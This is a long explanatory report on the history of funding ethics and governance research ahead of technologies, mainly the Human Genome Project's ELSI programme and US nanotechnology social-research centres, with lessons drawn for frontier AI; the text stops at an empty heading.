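# Funding ethics and governance research ahead of a technology: the record since the Human Genome Project and its lessons for frontier AI

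## Why fund ethics research before a technology arrives

Since 1989, governments, foundations and companies have paid researchers to study the ethics, law and social effects of technologies still in development. The practice began with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the whole human genetic sequence. It spread to nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), synthetic biology (the design of new biological systems) and artificial intelligence. Supporters expect early research to give lawmakers, funders and scientists time to act before a technology becomes established. Critics say that much of it concerns futures that may never arrive, and that it can crowd out rules for technology already in use. The disagreement stems from a problem of timing that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980.

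### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge argued that a society can control a technology most easily in its early stages, when nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the consequences are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

The motor car went through both stages. An Automobile Club officer, whose notes appeared in Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905), named dust as the chief cause of feeling against the car. The next summer, a minister told Parliament that he had passed complaints about dust to a Royal Commission (Hansard, 1906). Regulators addressed exhaust pollution much later, when millions of polluting cars were already on the road, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*. By then whole industries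 had an interest in keeping cars as they were, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

Some responses come late even when the risks are known. The European Environment Agency recounts that many experts warned of likely damage to health at a one-day US hearing on leaded petrol in 1925, when an equally effective alcohol additive was available. The United States adopted lead anyway and exported the practice. For several decades afterwards, nearly all the information came from industry and researchers it sponsored. As one result, according to Genus and Stirling, the findings of a single dominant authority in the 1930s led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Early funding is therefore needed not only for foresight but also so that someone other than the developer is producing evidence while the choice is still open.

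Experience since the 1970s shows that control is possible, although the dilemma, taken literally, would rule it out. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats knowledge and control as separate conditions, each of which can be more or less favourable. Even a new factory process usually gives off familiar pollutants, so regulators can often predict the harm. Civil aviation disasters are rare and hard to predict, but a small number of competent organisations run the system and can build in layers of safety. The hard cases include risks that depend on how people, markets and governments respond to an innovation, and capabilities too broad to define precisely.

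Most ethics research is among the hard cases. The chemistry of a genetic test is well understood, but whether an insurer uses the result against a customer depends on the insurer's incentives and on the law. Early research on social effects therefore faces the dilemma almost in full, and funders should expect many of the forecasts to be wrong.

Collingridge mostly recommended that societies keep several technical options open and prefer choices whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo, rather than try to forecast better. Many small power stations, for example, leave more room to change course than a few enormous ones, though they lose some economies of scale. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers on responsible innovation constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but engage much less with his remedy. A funder who took the remedy seriously would pay for research on how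 to keep a technology easy to change, as well as on what it might do.

### ELSI programmes, set-asides and anticipation

Four terms recur in the history of this funding. They describe different kinds of thing, and people often run them together.

An ELSI programme funds research on the ethical, legal and social implications of a technology while it is being developed. (In Europe the usual name was ELSA, with "aspects" for "implications".) The original programme was part of the Human Genome Project. Greenbaum (2026), in *Insights in ELSI in science and genetics 2024–2025*, describes it as an attempt to build reflection on genomics into the scientific enterprise. Its early questions were about genetic testing, privacy, discrimination, informed consent and eugenic misuse.

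A set-aside reserves a fixed share of a science budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The genome project had one, but an ELSI programme can also run on ordinary grants or a foundation's money. With a set-aside, ethics funding grows with science funding, and nobody has to argue for it again each year. The drawback is that the agency promoting the technology may also end up choosing which of its critics to fund.

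Anticipatory ethics is research that identifies a technology's ethical problems before the technology is widely used, so that designers or lawmakers can change course. *Researching the future*, a paper on scenarios for human genome editing, notes that bioethics has long valued such analysis as a way to reduce harm.

Anticipatory governance is broader than anticipatory ethics, which a philosopher can do alone, because it needs laboratories, citizens and public agencies to take part. The widely cited article *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* defines it as a capacity spread through society to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". Three activities build that capacity. Foresight means exploring several plausible futures, usually through scenarios that are not meant as predictions. Engagement involves the public while research is under way, and integration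 has social scientists work with natural scientists and engineers.

Officials have since adopted the broader term "anticipatory governance". At a 2024 meeting of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, ministers welcomed a framework that the OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* describes as a guide to responsible innovation. The framework covers shared values, forward-looking analysis, public engagement, adaptable regulation and international cooperation. Because this includes much more than research, a government can now endorse anticipatory governance without funding any ethics scholarship.

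### How a grant can reach policy

The papers a grant produces rarely change a rule by themselves. The money can have an effect in four ways: by training people, producing concepts and evidence, producing draft rules, and supporting standing advisory bodies.

Grants pay for doctoral students and junior researchers, some of whom later work in agencies, companies or legislatures. Grants also change what scientists learn. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal programme, endorsed scenarios partly as tools for teaching science students, according to *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, an article on anticipating emerging technologies. Influence through training is slow, and it is hard to trace because an official who raises the right question seldom credits the grant that paid for a doctorate ten years earlier.

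Research can also supply a concept that changes how people describe a problem, or evidence that settles a disputed fact. The experience of SYBHEL, a European project on synthetic biology and human health, suggests that officials find research easier to use when it concerns something they can already see. The project's researchers began with possible future implications and moved to regulation and current practice in the field. *Challenges for the European governance of synthetic biology for human health* connects that shift with the aim of being relevant to policy, though this is one project's account of itself.

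Some researchers go further and write the rule, or help write it, as a model law, a professional guideline or a code of conduct. OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) favours non-binding instruments because their drafters can revise them as a technology changes. One example is the OECD's recommendation on neurotechnology (devices that monitor or alter brain activity), which now has an accompanying toolkit with 13 implementation goals. A draft still needs a body with authority to adopt it, and a non-binding text also needs people willing to follow it.

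Standing advisory bodies give research a regular place in decisions. The US Congress set up its Office of Technology Assessment about fifty years ago, and the Netherlands created a counterpart in 1986 to inform its parliament. *Societal Risk Evaluation Scheme (SRES)*, a 2017 article on synthetic biology, discusses a more ambitious proposal that would give a government task force, a panel of stakeholders, and citizens with local or specialist knowledge formal input into oversight. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes, however, that technology assessment and environmental impact assessment have rarely informed collective decisions in advance, and have drifted towards easier questions or become largely procedural.

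Some routes are also easier to check than others. Anyone can compare a draft rule with the final law, and an advisory body leaves minutes and recommendations. Influence through people and concepts leaves much less evidence. A programme that led to no law may therefore still have done good, but a funder can also claim this kind of influence when there was none.

All four depend on money that a government can withdraw. *Discovery as public infrastructure*, a recent article on the social contract for science, reports that hundreds of active US National Science Foundation awards have been terminated since early 2025.

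### How a promise becomes a requirement

Funding for a technology usually follows promises about what it will do, and funding for early ethics research follows funding for the technology. The sociology of expectations, a field that grew out of innovation studies in the early 1990s, examines how this happens. Its central finding is that expectations about a technology's future give people reasons to act, and their actions make that future more likely.

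The process is cyclical and begins with a loose claim that some field holds promise. Researchers, firms and ministries take an interest, partly because they see rivals doing so, and the field becomes something a serious company or country is expected to pursue. Funders and users then turn the claim into specific requirements, such as a performance target or a milestone, which researchers must meet to keep their support. People revise the claim up or down as results come in, and the cycle starts again. When results disappoint for long enough, funders withdraw their money.

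One early study examined membrane technology, the fine filtration of liquids and gases. Engineers at its conferences wanted to know what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far the Californian companies had got. They talked about the risk of being left behind. One interviewee took the sociologist's presence as evidence that the field was worth taking seriously, since a university was studying its history.

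Investors and ministers can read a large programme on the ethics of a technology as a sign that the technology is coming. Researchers who set out to question a promise may therefore strengthen it, which was part of the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's objection to the ethics of nanotechnology. Still, a promise that goes beyond the evidence isn't necessarily deceptive, because nobody can prove that a radically new technology works before someone has paid to build it. Some scholars think a degree of exaggeration is what gets useful inventions made.

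Some expectations grow into visions of a whole society. Sheila Jasanoff, who directed a Harvard project on the subject, calls these sociotechnical imaginaries: "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". They rest on shared ideas of the social life that science and technology could bring about. An imaginary is larger in scale than a promise such as "This membrane will clean water cheaply". It is closer to a government's settled belief that the country's future lies in biotechnology, with ministries and budgets built around it. *Shaping the future*, by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, explains that the first version of the concept, in 2009, dealt with nations, and that Jasanoff's 2015 redefinition was broader. The Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* notes that such imagined futures help to justify new investment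 in science.

The concept is itself the product of a grant from the National Science Foundation, which funded the Harvard project, as the Harvard STS Program acknowledges. The project's own report traces the idea's spread to East Asia and into legal scholarship. Its examples show scholars taking up the idea, so the concept route worked as intended among academics, but they don't show that the idea changed any rules.

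National AI strategies show how an imaginary, or shared vision of the future, shapes policy. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach saw a lock-in, in which governments came under pressure to show returns on their investments and fulfil their promises, so each commitment made the next one harder to refuse.

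### Three forms of displacement

An imagined future that can attract money and commitment may also divert them from other uses. Displacement of governance occurs when such a future diverts attention, money or authority from governing the present technology, or when people use it as a reason to delay or block rules. The charge that this happens has three versions, and each needs different evidence.

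Discussing what a technology may become can draw the attention of officials, journalists and scholars away from what it does now. Oldenburg and Papyshev make this claim about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. They argue that treating that future as settled shifts governance towards speculative long-term dangers. To show this, a critic would need to find present harms losing coverage or legislative time as future ones gain it. The claim assumes a fixed supply of attention, which is doubtful. Management fashions do seem to crowd one another out, because managers can follow only a few at once, but industry analysts track hundreds of hyped digital technologies at the same time.

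Attention to predicted AI catastrophes can redirect both money and experts. Oldenburg and Papyshev also report that these predictions shape funding priorities in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good. Whether this takes money from other research depends on how the funder would otherwise have spent it. A donor who cares only about extinction would not have funded research on biased hiring software, but a public agency with a fixed budget has less left for that research if it funds work on extinction. People are scarcer than money in a small field, so even a programme paid for entirely with new funds could pull scholars away from present problems.

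Finally, someone can cite an imagined future as a reason to delay or block a rule. Oldenburg and Papyshev find this among accelerationists, who want faster AI development and call regulation premature and a threat to innovation and geopolitical advantage. This version is the easiest to test, because it requires a specific rule that stalled or failed after a decision-maker cited the imagined future against it. Even so, the stated reason may not be the real one, since a company that objects to a rule's cost has a strong incentive to talk about the future instead.

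Oldenburg and Papyshev's own evidence cannot settle any of the three, because they compared texts, which can show how people argue but not what a legislature did as a result. They chose one text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harms to marginalised communities. The comparison also complicates the charge, because it shows that belief in a dramatic future can produce demands for more rules as well as fewer. The institute that fears extinction wants governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, while Andreessen wants regulators out of the way because he imagines a future of abundance.

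## The Human Genome Project's ethics programme

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and was the first large US science programme to reserve part of its budget for studying its effects on society. Grants for this research have continued for more than 35 years, longer than in any later programme of this kind. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House science official, has proposed copying the model for AI.

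### How 3 percent became law

In the autumn of 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, took charge of genome research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Answering a reporter's question at a press conference on his appointment, he committed 3 to 5 percent of the project's budget to its ethical, legal and social implications. Congress had not demanded this, though people often think it did. Eric Juengst, a bioethicist who ran the NIH ethics programme from 1990 to 1994, writes in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that the congressional subcommittee that funded NIH was as surprised as the scientists were. Watson later told the Academy of Achievement that he had named the figure "without thinking", and that it was probably the wisest thing he had done in a decade.

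Two feasibility studies for the project had already warned that institutions might use genetic test results to stigmatise people or deny them opportunities. But nobody had suggested that the project should pay for research on the problem, and some of Watson's colleagues thought the idea foolish. At a 1990 briefing, one senior NIH official asked why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson replied that the issue was already out in the open, and the official asked why he wanted to give it more publicity.

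The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, had no ethics budget at first. At a hearing in 1989, Senator Al Gore told one of its officials that setting money aside would signal whether the department was serious, and it later committed 3 percent of its genome research funds. NIH also began at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991. The NIH Revitalization Act of June 1993 kept directors from ending this funding on their own by requiring the agency's genome centre to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on the ethical and legal issues the project raised (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*).

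NIH spent $1.57 million on the programme in 1990, $18.9 million in 2016 and $23 million in 2021. The 2021 figure was 5.26 percent of the $437 million that the genome institute (the former centre, renamed in 1997) spent on external research. The $437 million excludes in-house laboratories and administration, so the programme's share of the institute's whole budget was lower. By the end of fiscal year 1999, NIH had spent a total of more than $58 million and the Energy Department $18.2 million. The department closed its programme once the first genome sequence was complete.

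These sums were large for bioethics but small for genomics. By 1993 the NIH programme had paid out just over $10 million in total, about as much as one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received that year. In 2020 roughly two-thirds of the programme's money went to projects researchers proposed themselves and one-third to topics the programme chose. About $4 million of that year's budget paid for training.

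### Grants and a working group

The programme had two parts. One gave grants to outside scholars. The other, a working group shared by NIH and the Energy Department, advised on the grants and drafted policy of its own.

The grants worked like other NIH grants. Academics applied, a panel of experts scored the proposals, and an advisory council reviewed them again. The 1990 call for proposals listed nine topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, commercialisation, the history of eugenics and the definition of disease. By September 1991 NIH had funded 25 grants and ten conferences, which mostly produced books and articles. The first recipients came from a narrow group. Hanna (1995), in *Society's Choices*, found that nearly $900,000 went to eight white men in academic and science-policy posts, all of whom had already published widely on the subjects they proposed to study.

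The working group began in 1989 under Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist, with six other members. They were temporary consultants whom the genome centre's director could dismiss at will, and under federal law the group did not exist between meetings. Despite this weak formal position, it took on a great deal. Representative David Obey was pressing Watson for practical results, and Watson urged the group to be "proactive". In 1990 it settled on four priorities: the introduction of new genetic tests into medicine, privacy, discrimination by insurers and employers, and education.

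Cystic fibrosis was the test case for new genetic tests. Scientists had recently found the gene, and laboratories would soon be able to test whether healthy people carried it. The group persuaded NIH to fund trials of such testing, and in late 1991 eight institutions shared $1 million to study how well people understood their results and whether the results harmed them. Hanna complained that the work came too late for the policy debate. By August 1992 the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's research agency, had concluded that carrier screening was already entering normal practice. But the studies provided the basis for an NIH consensus conference in 1997, whose recommendations the professional colleges of obstetricians and geneticists then used in their guidelines. This history comes from *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, by Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, two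 former directors of the programme.

The Energy Department commissioned scholars to write a model privacy law, which reached the Maryland legislature as a bill in 1995. The education effort was looser, and the working group hosted only one of the roughly twenty public forums that the programme sponsored.

Congress doubted that the programme was an effective way of making policy. At a hearing in October 1991, Representative Bob Wise asked the NIH director, Bernadine Healy, how the programme's recommendations for legislation would reach Congress. Healy replied that they would go up through the health department and, if appropriate, to the White House. She also described the programme as quite independent. In April 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations reported that the two agencies' programmes supported academic research well but had no process for turning findings into recommendations.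 It wanted the secretaries of health and energy to set up a formal advisory commission, using part of the ethics grant money. Juengst thought this verdict came too early, because none of the working group's initiatives had yet finished.

### The break of 1996

Francis Collins, the geneticist who succeeded Watson in 1993, began by strengthening the working group. He had helped find a breast cancer gene and felt responsible for exposing thousands of women to possible discrimination, so he wanted practical results quickly. In December 1993 he argued that the group should act more like a policymaking body. He gave it two professional staff, paid from the budget of his new in-house laboratories, and added clinicians, members of the public and genome scientists.

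A stronger group was also more likely to come into conflict with the institute that housed it. Lori Andrews, a law professor, became chair in 1995. Early in 1996 Collins vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, the study of how genes influence behaviour, which has an ugly history. Andrews resigned in February, saying that the genome centre had interfered with the group's budget and position statements. She also accused Collins of starting to "stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member whom the group had neither nominated nor voted on. Collins denied that he had stopped the group from expressing opinions, but conceded that its autonomy had limits because "it is not a free-standing commission".

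The sociologist Troy Duster stepped in temporarily and asked for the group to become independent of the genome centre. He also said it looked absurd to spend 95 percent of the money on sequencing and 5 percent on social consequences when genetic diagnosis was so far ahead of treatment, and suggested a 50:50 split.

On April 30 Collins and his counterpart at the Energy Department appointed a committee to evaluate the working group. In its findings, delivered that December and published as *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*, the committee said that the group had a confusing mission and had given less advice on the research grants than it might have. The committee also recorded serious concerns that the group lacked resources and independence, that it had conflicts with the genome centre's own policy staff, and that the staff had withheld information. The claim about withheld information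 was disputed, and the committee declined to settle it.

The committee's main objection was to the group's place in government. It thought a centre whose job was to map and sequence genes was the wrong place to make policy on health insurance or employment. One of the group's task forces was technically a subcommittee of a subcommittee of an advisory council. The committee recommended that the genome project keep the research grants, with a small panel to review them, and that policy move up to a chartered committee in the health secretary's office. It also asked NIH to coordinate ethics work across its institutes.

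The remaining members of the working group resigned in anticipation of the change. In February 1997 the genome centre's advisory council endorsed all three recommendations. In July, after the group's advisory and policy work had ended, the two agencies created a new panel to evaluate and plan the research. The health secretary chartered a committee on genetic testing in June 1998, and a successor committee with a wider remit operated until 2011.

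Participants still disagree about the motive. Boyer and McEwen describe the evaluation as part of routine five-year planning. Dolan and colleagues present a harsher reading, that Collins used it to get rid of a body whose agenda had moved away from NIH's, but leave the reader to decide. The committee was appointed about two months after Andrews resigned, which makes "routine" hard to accept. But it reported that the centre's staff may have kept information from the critics, which a committee picked to silence them would be unlikely to do. Its members included Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist who had written about how the genome project set its priorities. Its report was unanimous, according to *ELSI Report Now on HGMIS Web Site* (Human Genome News, 1996).

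Whatever Collins intended, the programme no longer had a way to speak on policy, though it kept its funding. Later advisory groups reviewed the grants and suggested priorities to the institute's council. In a 2003 paper, one of these groups wrote that the institute had "no mandate to oversee the development of policies". The group proposed that researchers produce the knowledge and that the institute's policy and communications office pass it to policymakers.

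### Changes in the law, and who deserves credit

Dolan and colleagues say that ethics research contributed to several changes in the law. At least one of them is affiliated with a centre that the programme funds, and another member of the group, Mildred Cho, did some of the early research on gene patents with the programme's support. They know the history well, but they aren't disinterested, and neither are Boyer and McEwen.

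The claim about health insurance goes back to a task force that the working group formed in 1991 with insurers, employers' benefit plans, consumer groups and scholars with ethics grants. The task force concluded that the only secure way to end genetic discrimination in health insurance was to stop insurers from pricing individuals by risk. It recommended basic coverage for everyone, whatever their past, present or likely future health. At an awards dinner, Wexler briefed Hillary Clinton, who was leading the White House work on health reform. The administration put the recommendations into its 1993 health bill, which failed.

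The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 then included a much smaller protection, under which a genetic test result, without any disease, could not count as a pre-existing condition. The evidence of influence is good as far as the failed bill, but Dolan and colleagues do not trace who carried the idea from that bill into the Act.

The record on employment is easier to follow. In April 1991 the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the main federal laws against job discrimination, to treat genetic discrimination as a violation of the new Americans with Disabilities Act. The commission refused, reasoning that a test for future risk does not identify an existing disability. Three years of argument followed, involving ethics grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department, and by April 1995 the commission had changed its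 position. Hanna, writing before the reversal, had expected such a change to be difficult. The new position was an agency's reading of a law, so a later commission could have reversed it.

The achievement supporters cite most often is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) of 2008. It bars health insurers from using genetic information to decide eligibility or set premiums, and employers from using it in hiring, firing or promotion. Boyer and McEwen say that the programme's early studies of discrimination laid a foundation for the law. That is plausible, because discrimination dominated the first years of grants and the working group made it a priority in 1990. But the influence they describe is indirect, and the record would look much the same whether the research had mattered a little or a lot. The Office of Technology Assessment, the Institute of Medicine and the insurers'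 own trade associations were all studying genetic testing at about the same time. The first federal bill dates from 1995, and many states passed their own laws, so Congress had many other reasons to act during the thirteen years it took to pass GINA.

The claim that the early research led to GINA faces a further difficulty, because the insurance task force had argued against the kind of law that GINA became. Its members thought genetic and non-genetic risk were becoming harder to separate, as researchers found both kinds of cause in the same diseases, and that policy should abandon the distinction. GINA depends on that distinction. The Act protects a healthy woman with a breast cancer mutation, but once she has cancer, it does not stop an insurer from acting on the diagnosis. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which stopped health insurers from refusing people or charging them more because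 of illness, came closer to what the task force wanted. If the early research led to GINA, it did so by establishing genetic discrimination as a problem, since Congress did not follow the programme's best-known advice on how to solve it.

GINA also has large gaps. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, where predicting someone's health far into the future is most useful to insurers. It exempts employers with fewer than 15 workers.

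The feared discrimination was also uncommon, at least in health insurance. In *Laws Restricting Health Insurers' Use of Genetic Information* (2000), Mark Hall and Stephen Rich compared states with and without their own genetic discrimination laws. In both groups, they found almost no well-documented cases of health insurers asking for or using predictive test results from healthy people. Employers had a worse record, and Congress cited a court case over screening at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in the text of GINA. Congress also cited the concern that fear of discrimination might lead people to avoid tests and stay out of research.

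Critics can cite this evidence to argue that ethicists exaggerate harms. Defenders can answer that few healthy people had predictive test results in 2000, so insurers had little to misuse, and that a law meant to prevent a practice should come before the practice is widespread. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows what insurers would have done once testing became cheap. The gaps in the Act are a better ground for criticism, since they leave people unprotected where insurers have the strongest reason to ask for test results.

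The last claim concerns the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling against Myriad Genetics, which held patents on two genes linked to breast cancer. The court decided that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA merely by isolating it. Ethics research had informed a report by the health secretary's advisory committee on genetics, and the report became part of the evidence in the case. That committee succeeded the one that took over policy after 1996, so in this instance the new arrangement worked as its designers had hoped.

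It also took a long time. The 1993 law had named patents as an issue for the programme to study. Hanna found that the working group had neglected commercial questions in its first agenda, partly because members believed other staff were handling them. Boyer and McEwen acknowledge years of difficulty, and say the programme had a major influence only after it began funding larger research centres in 2004, one of them at Duke University. The size of that influence is uncertain, because the justices relied on an old rule that products of nature are not patentable, and research on how patents affected patients could have helped only indirectly.

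### Rules for the scientists themselves

The programme's clearest effects were on how geneticists treat the people they study. Juengst's favourite example began at a conference in February 1991, where scientists and patients' groups raised questions about research on families with inherited disease, such as whether a researcher could use one relative to recruit another and whether subjects should hear about early, unreliable results. A second meeting, in 1992, showed that laboratories had each worked out their own, conflicting answers. The NIH office that protects research subjects then took up the problem, and within about a year it had added a chapter to the guidebook it sends to every ethics review board in the country.

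An alliance of patients' groups rewrote the guidance as questions for families to ask and distributed them through about two hundred organisations. Biology editors followed the arguments of a philosopher with an ethics grant and condemned the common practice of disguising family trees in journals instead of asking the family's permission. None of these topics had been among the working group's priorities.

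Researchers had long assumed that they could reuse stored tissue samples without consent if they removed the names. Scholars funded by the programme questioned this, and in 1995 a group of them and other experts recommended that scientists get fresh consent or a formal waiver. Many scientists objected to the cost and delay. Boyer and McEwen write that the recommendations nevertheless became the foundation for many of today's consent procedures, and that fears about privacy grew as it became easier to identify people from their DNA.

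The programme was well placed to win these arguments because NIH pays for the research, interprets the rules that govern it and can make consent a condition of funding. NIH has no such power over insurers, so the programme achieved less on insurance.

### A political tax, and the defence of an "un-commission"

Some observers thought Watson had created the programme to protect the genome project. Hanna reports the view that it was an "unavoidable political tax", a small payment that kept Congress and the public from obstructing the science. The most damaging evidence, if Andrews's account is right, came from Watson himself, who said at a meeting on genetics policy that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", preferably headed by Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star.

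The remark is second-hand, from someone who had resigned over the programme's independence, and Watson may have been joking. It also fits poorly with what he did. He pushed the working group to take up policy, urged it to seek money for the cystic fibrosis trials and wanted its members to include a molecular biologist who was sceptical of the genome project. But he did see political advantage in the arrangement. When the Energy Department hesitated over its own ethics money, he warned its officials that Congress would "chop your head off".

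A related criticism is that scholars will go easy on a project that pays them. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a campaigning group, refused to apply for grants for this reason. The question of whether the genome project should go ahead at all was effectively excluded from the start. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two early grantees, noted that it had received no priority rating. They found this unremarkable, since the project was hardly the right body to fund an independent judgement on its own worth. Asked whether the project would distort molecular biology, Lander replied that it was much more likely to distort bioethics. Scholars with grants to study genetic testing have less time to work on other problems, such as the plight of people without health insurance.

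Juengst accepted that the programme could not rank the genome project against other uses of public money, but defended it on other points. Peer review limited officials' influence over what grantees wrote. NIH cancelled one approved conference, but reinstated the conference after the decision caused a national controversy. Grantees also criticised genome science in print. A sociologist studied the metaphors scientists used to promote the project, and a historian questioned its basic concepts. One geneticist called the project the only federal science programme he had seen "that feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst thought these critics might even stop the project by persuading Congress to cut its budget. They never came close to doing so, and the critical books he cites were more about the culture of genomics than its funding.

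Juengst answered the charge that the programme could not make policy by rejecting the premise that it should. A national commission has a fixed remit and a limited life, and political disputes can end it. Congress's bioethics board had collapsed over abortion without issuing a report. Juengst instead proposed an "un-commission", a lasting community of scholars, professionals and patients who would watch a field, notice problems that nobody had put on an agenda and take each one to whoever could deal with it. He argued that trying to turn the working group into a commission would invite people to judge it by a standard it could not meet. He wrote this just before the 1996 conflict, which supported his argument.

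The family studies show that an un-commission can work, but they are a favourable case because a willing regulator was available. Hanna's objection applies where there is no such regulator. She argued that articles in academic journals do not reach legislators by themselves, and that the only citizens who can set the agenda are those able to write a grant application. She proposed a broader, better-staffed body that would publish clear summaries of the research.

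Dolan and colleagues partly agree with both sides. They think that agencies outside NIH should make national science policy, and that funders should not require ethics research to show a direct effect on it. Before the programme existed, they point out, there was almost no scholarship to help people think about the social effects of a new technology. But they also say that someone has to report the findings to government, and that funders should specify who. If funders give academics this job, they should choose people trained in policy and support them properly. Otherwise, they should stop asking for policy results in grant applications.

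### The programme in 2026

The President's budget proposal for 2026 would have made the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) part of another NIH institute, according to NHGRI's budget page. Congress kept the institute separate and gave it $663.2 million, according to Hutter (2026), in *Director's Update*, and the President's request for 2027 is $620 million. In May 2026, staff proposed renewing the calls for ethics grants with only minor changes. *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026) proposes grants of up to five years, covering the design of genomic research, its use in health care, public beliefs about it, and the organisations involved.

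Sharing the results has become harder. The institute has lost its communications staff, cannot update its website and does not know whether it will keep the site, according to its advisers' *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026). The 2003 plan had relied on staff of this kind to carry research to policymakers.

In 2022, Dolan and colleagues suggested a new review of the programme's grants. They suspected that it might find few studies critical of genome science and many designed to win public acceptance for it. Programme staff have since analysed the more than 600 projects funded over 35 years. The advisers discussed this analysis in September 2025 and asked whether it would reveal gaps in the topics covered. At their next meeting, in January 2026, they urged the institute to tell researchers that it still valued their work and had money to fund it.

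## Research centres for nanotechnology and synthetic biology

The genome project's ethics programme paid most of its scholars to work apart from the laboratories. In the 2000s the US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried two ways to bring social scientists and laboratory scientists closer together. For nanotechnology, it funded stand-alone centres for social research, including one at Arizona State University. For synthetic biology, it required a large engineering centre, SynBERC, to include its own social science team. The Arizona centre ran for eleven years and trained many researchers, but had little visible effect on regulation. At SynBERC, the anthropologist who led the social science team lost that role in 2010 and resigned in 2011.

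### What the 2003 act required

The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) gave the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton had started in 2000, a legal basis. It required the programme to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns while the technology was still in development. Congress gave two examples, the enhancement of human intelligence and "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Ethicists were soon arguing about both prospects.

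The act required the programme to fund research on social concerns, and required each large nanotechnology research centre to do some work on them. Agencies had to combine this research with the technical work "insofar as possible". The programme's coordinating office had to arrange regular public discussions, for example through citizens' panels.

Congress did not set aside money for these duties, as it had by law for the genome programme. It asked only for an annual report of what agencies had spent. The act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. Less than 1 percent of that was for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the one that regulates chemicals.

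NSF first planned a single centre for nanotechnology and society, at about $13 million. It then split the award, giving Arizona State $6.2 million and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million for 2005 to 2010 (Guston, *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, 2010). With renewals, the two centres cost more than $23 million over a decade, according to the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024). That is a little over $2 million a year, while the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act authorised NSF alone to spend between $385 million and $476 million a year on nanotechnology. The figure for the centres leaves out smaller social science grants and research on safety, so it understates total spending on such work.

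The smaller award also led the Arizona centre to drop two of the four themes in its proposal. One was equity and political economy, though a theme on equity returned later. The other was environmental health and safety, the subject that regulators most needed to understand.

### The Arizona centre and its scenarios

David Guston, a political scientist, directed the centre throughout. Its method, "real-time technology assessment", was to study a technology's social effects while the research was going on. Staff tracked patents and publications, surveyed scientists and the public, wrote scenarios and worked inside laboratories. This work was meant to build the three capacities of anticipatory governance: foresight, public engagement and integration with laboratory science.

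Guston uses "governance" to mean everything between letting a technology develop freely and banning it, including licences, liability, patents, codes of conduct, protest and the choices scientists make in the lab. He also argues that the three capacities depend on one another. Citizens need descriptions of possible futures to discuss, and scientists can't take account of public values unless someone has collected them. In his view, this justified a large centre with long-term funding, because a series of small grants would have kept the activities separate.

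When the centre began its foresight work, Guston noticed that the nanotechnology products then on sale showed little of the revolutionary potential that justified the investment. To give people something concrete to argue about, the centre wrote short fictional scenes based on the scientific literature for its NanoFutures project. One described a brain chip that loads information while its owner sleeps, and another described a sewage works that sequences the DNA in waste water to find out where people are. Nanoscientists checked the scenes for technical errors before the centre sent them to classrooms and elsewhere.

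That check is limited, because a nanoscientist can judge whether a device might work but has no special knowledge of whether anyone would build it or whether a government would allow it. In *Negotiating Plausibility*, Selin (2014) treats plausibility as something the project's participants had to negotiate. The centre's researchers came to think the concept of plausibility was underdeveloped, and held an international workshop on it in 2009.

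The centre also ran scenario workshops for particular research groups. One group was building a table-top device to scan small samples of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appeared. The centre brought the researchers together with several kinds of stakeholder to develop scenarios for such a device, and published a report, Selin's *The Future of Medical Diagnostics* (2008). Guston writes that the workshop led the scientists to change the focus of their research. A second workshop helped an energy group prepare for a competition to turn sunlight into liquid fuel. In a third, the centre's staff imagined futures for anticipatory governance.

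The diagnostics workshop is the best evidence that scenarios affected the science, but it is weak evidence. Guston, who was describing his own centre, reports the change in a single sentence and does not say what the group stopped or started doing. It is also unclear how much the scenarios themselves contributed, since any serious discussion with outsiders about who would use the device might have had the same effect.

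### The citizens' forum of 2008

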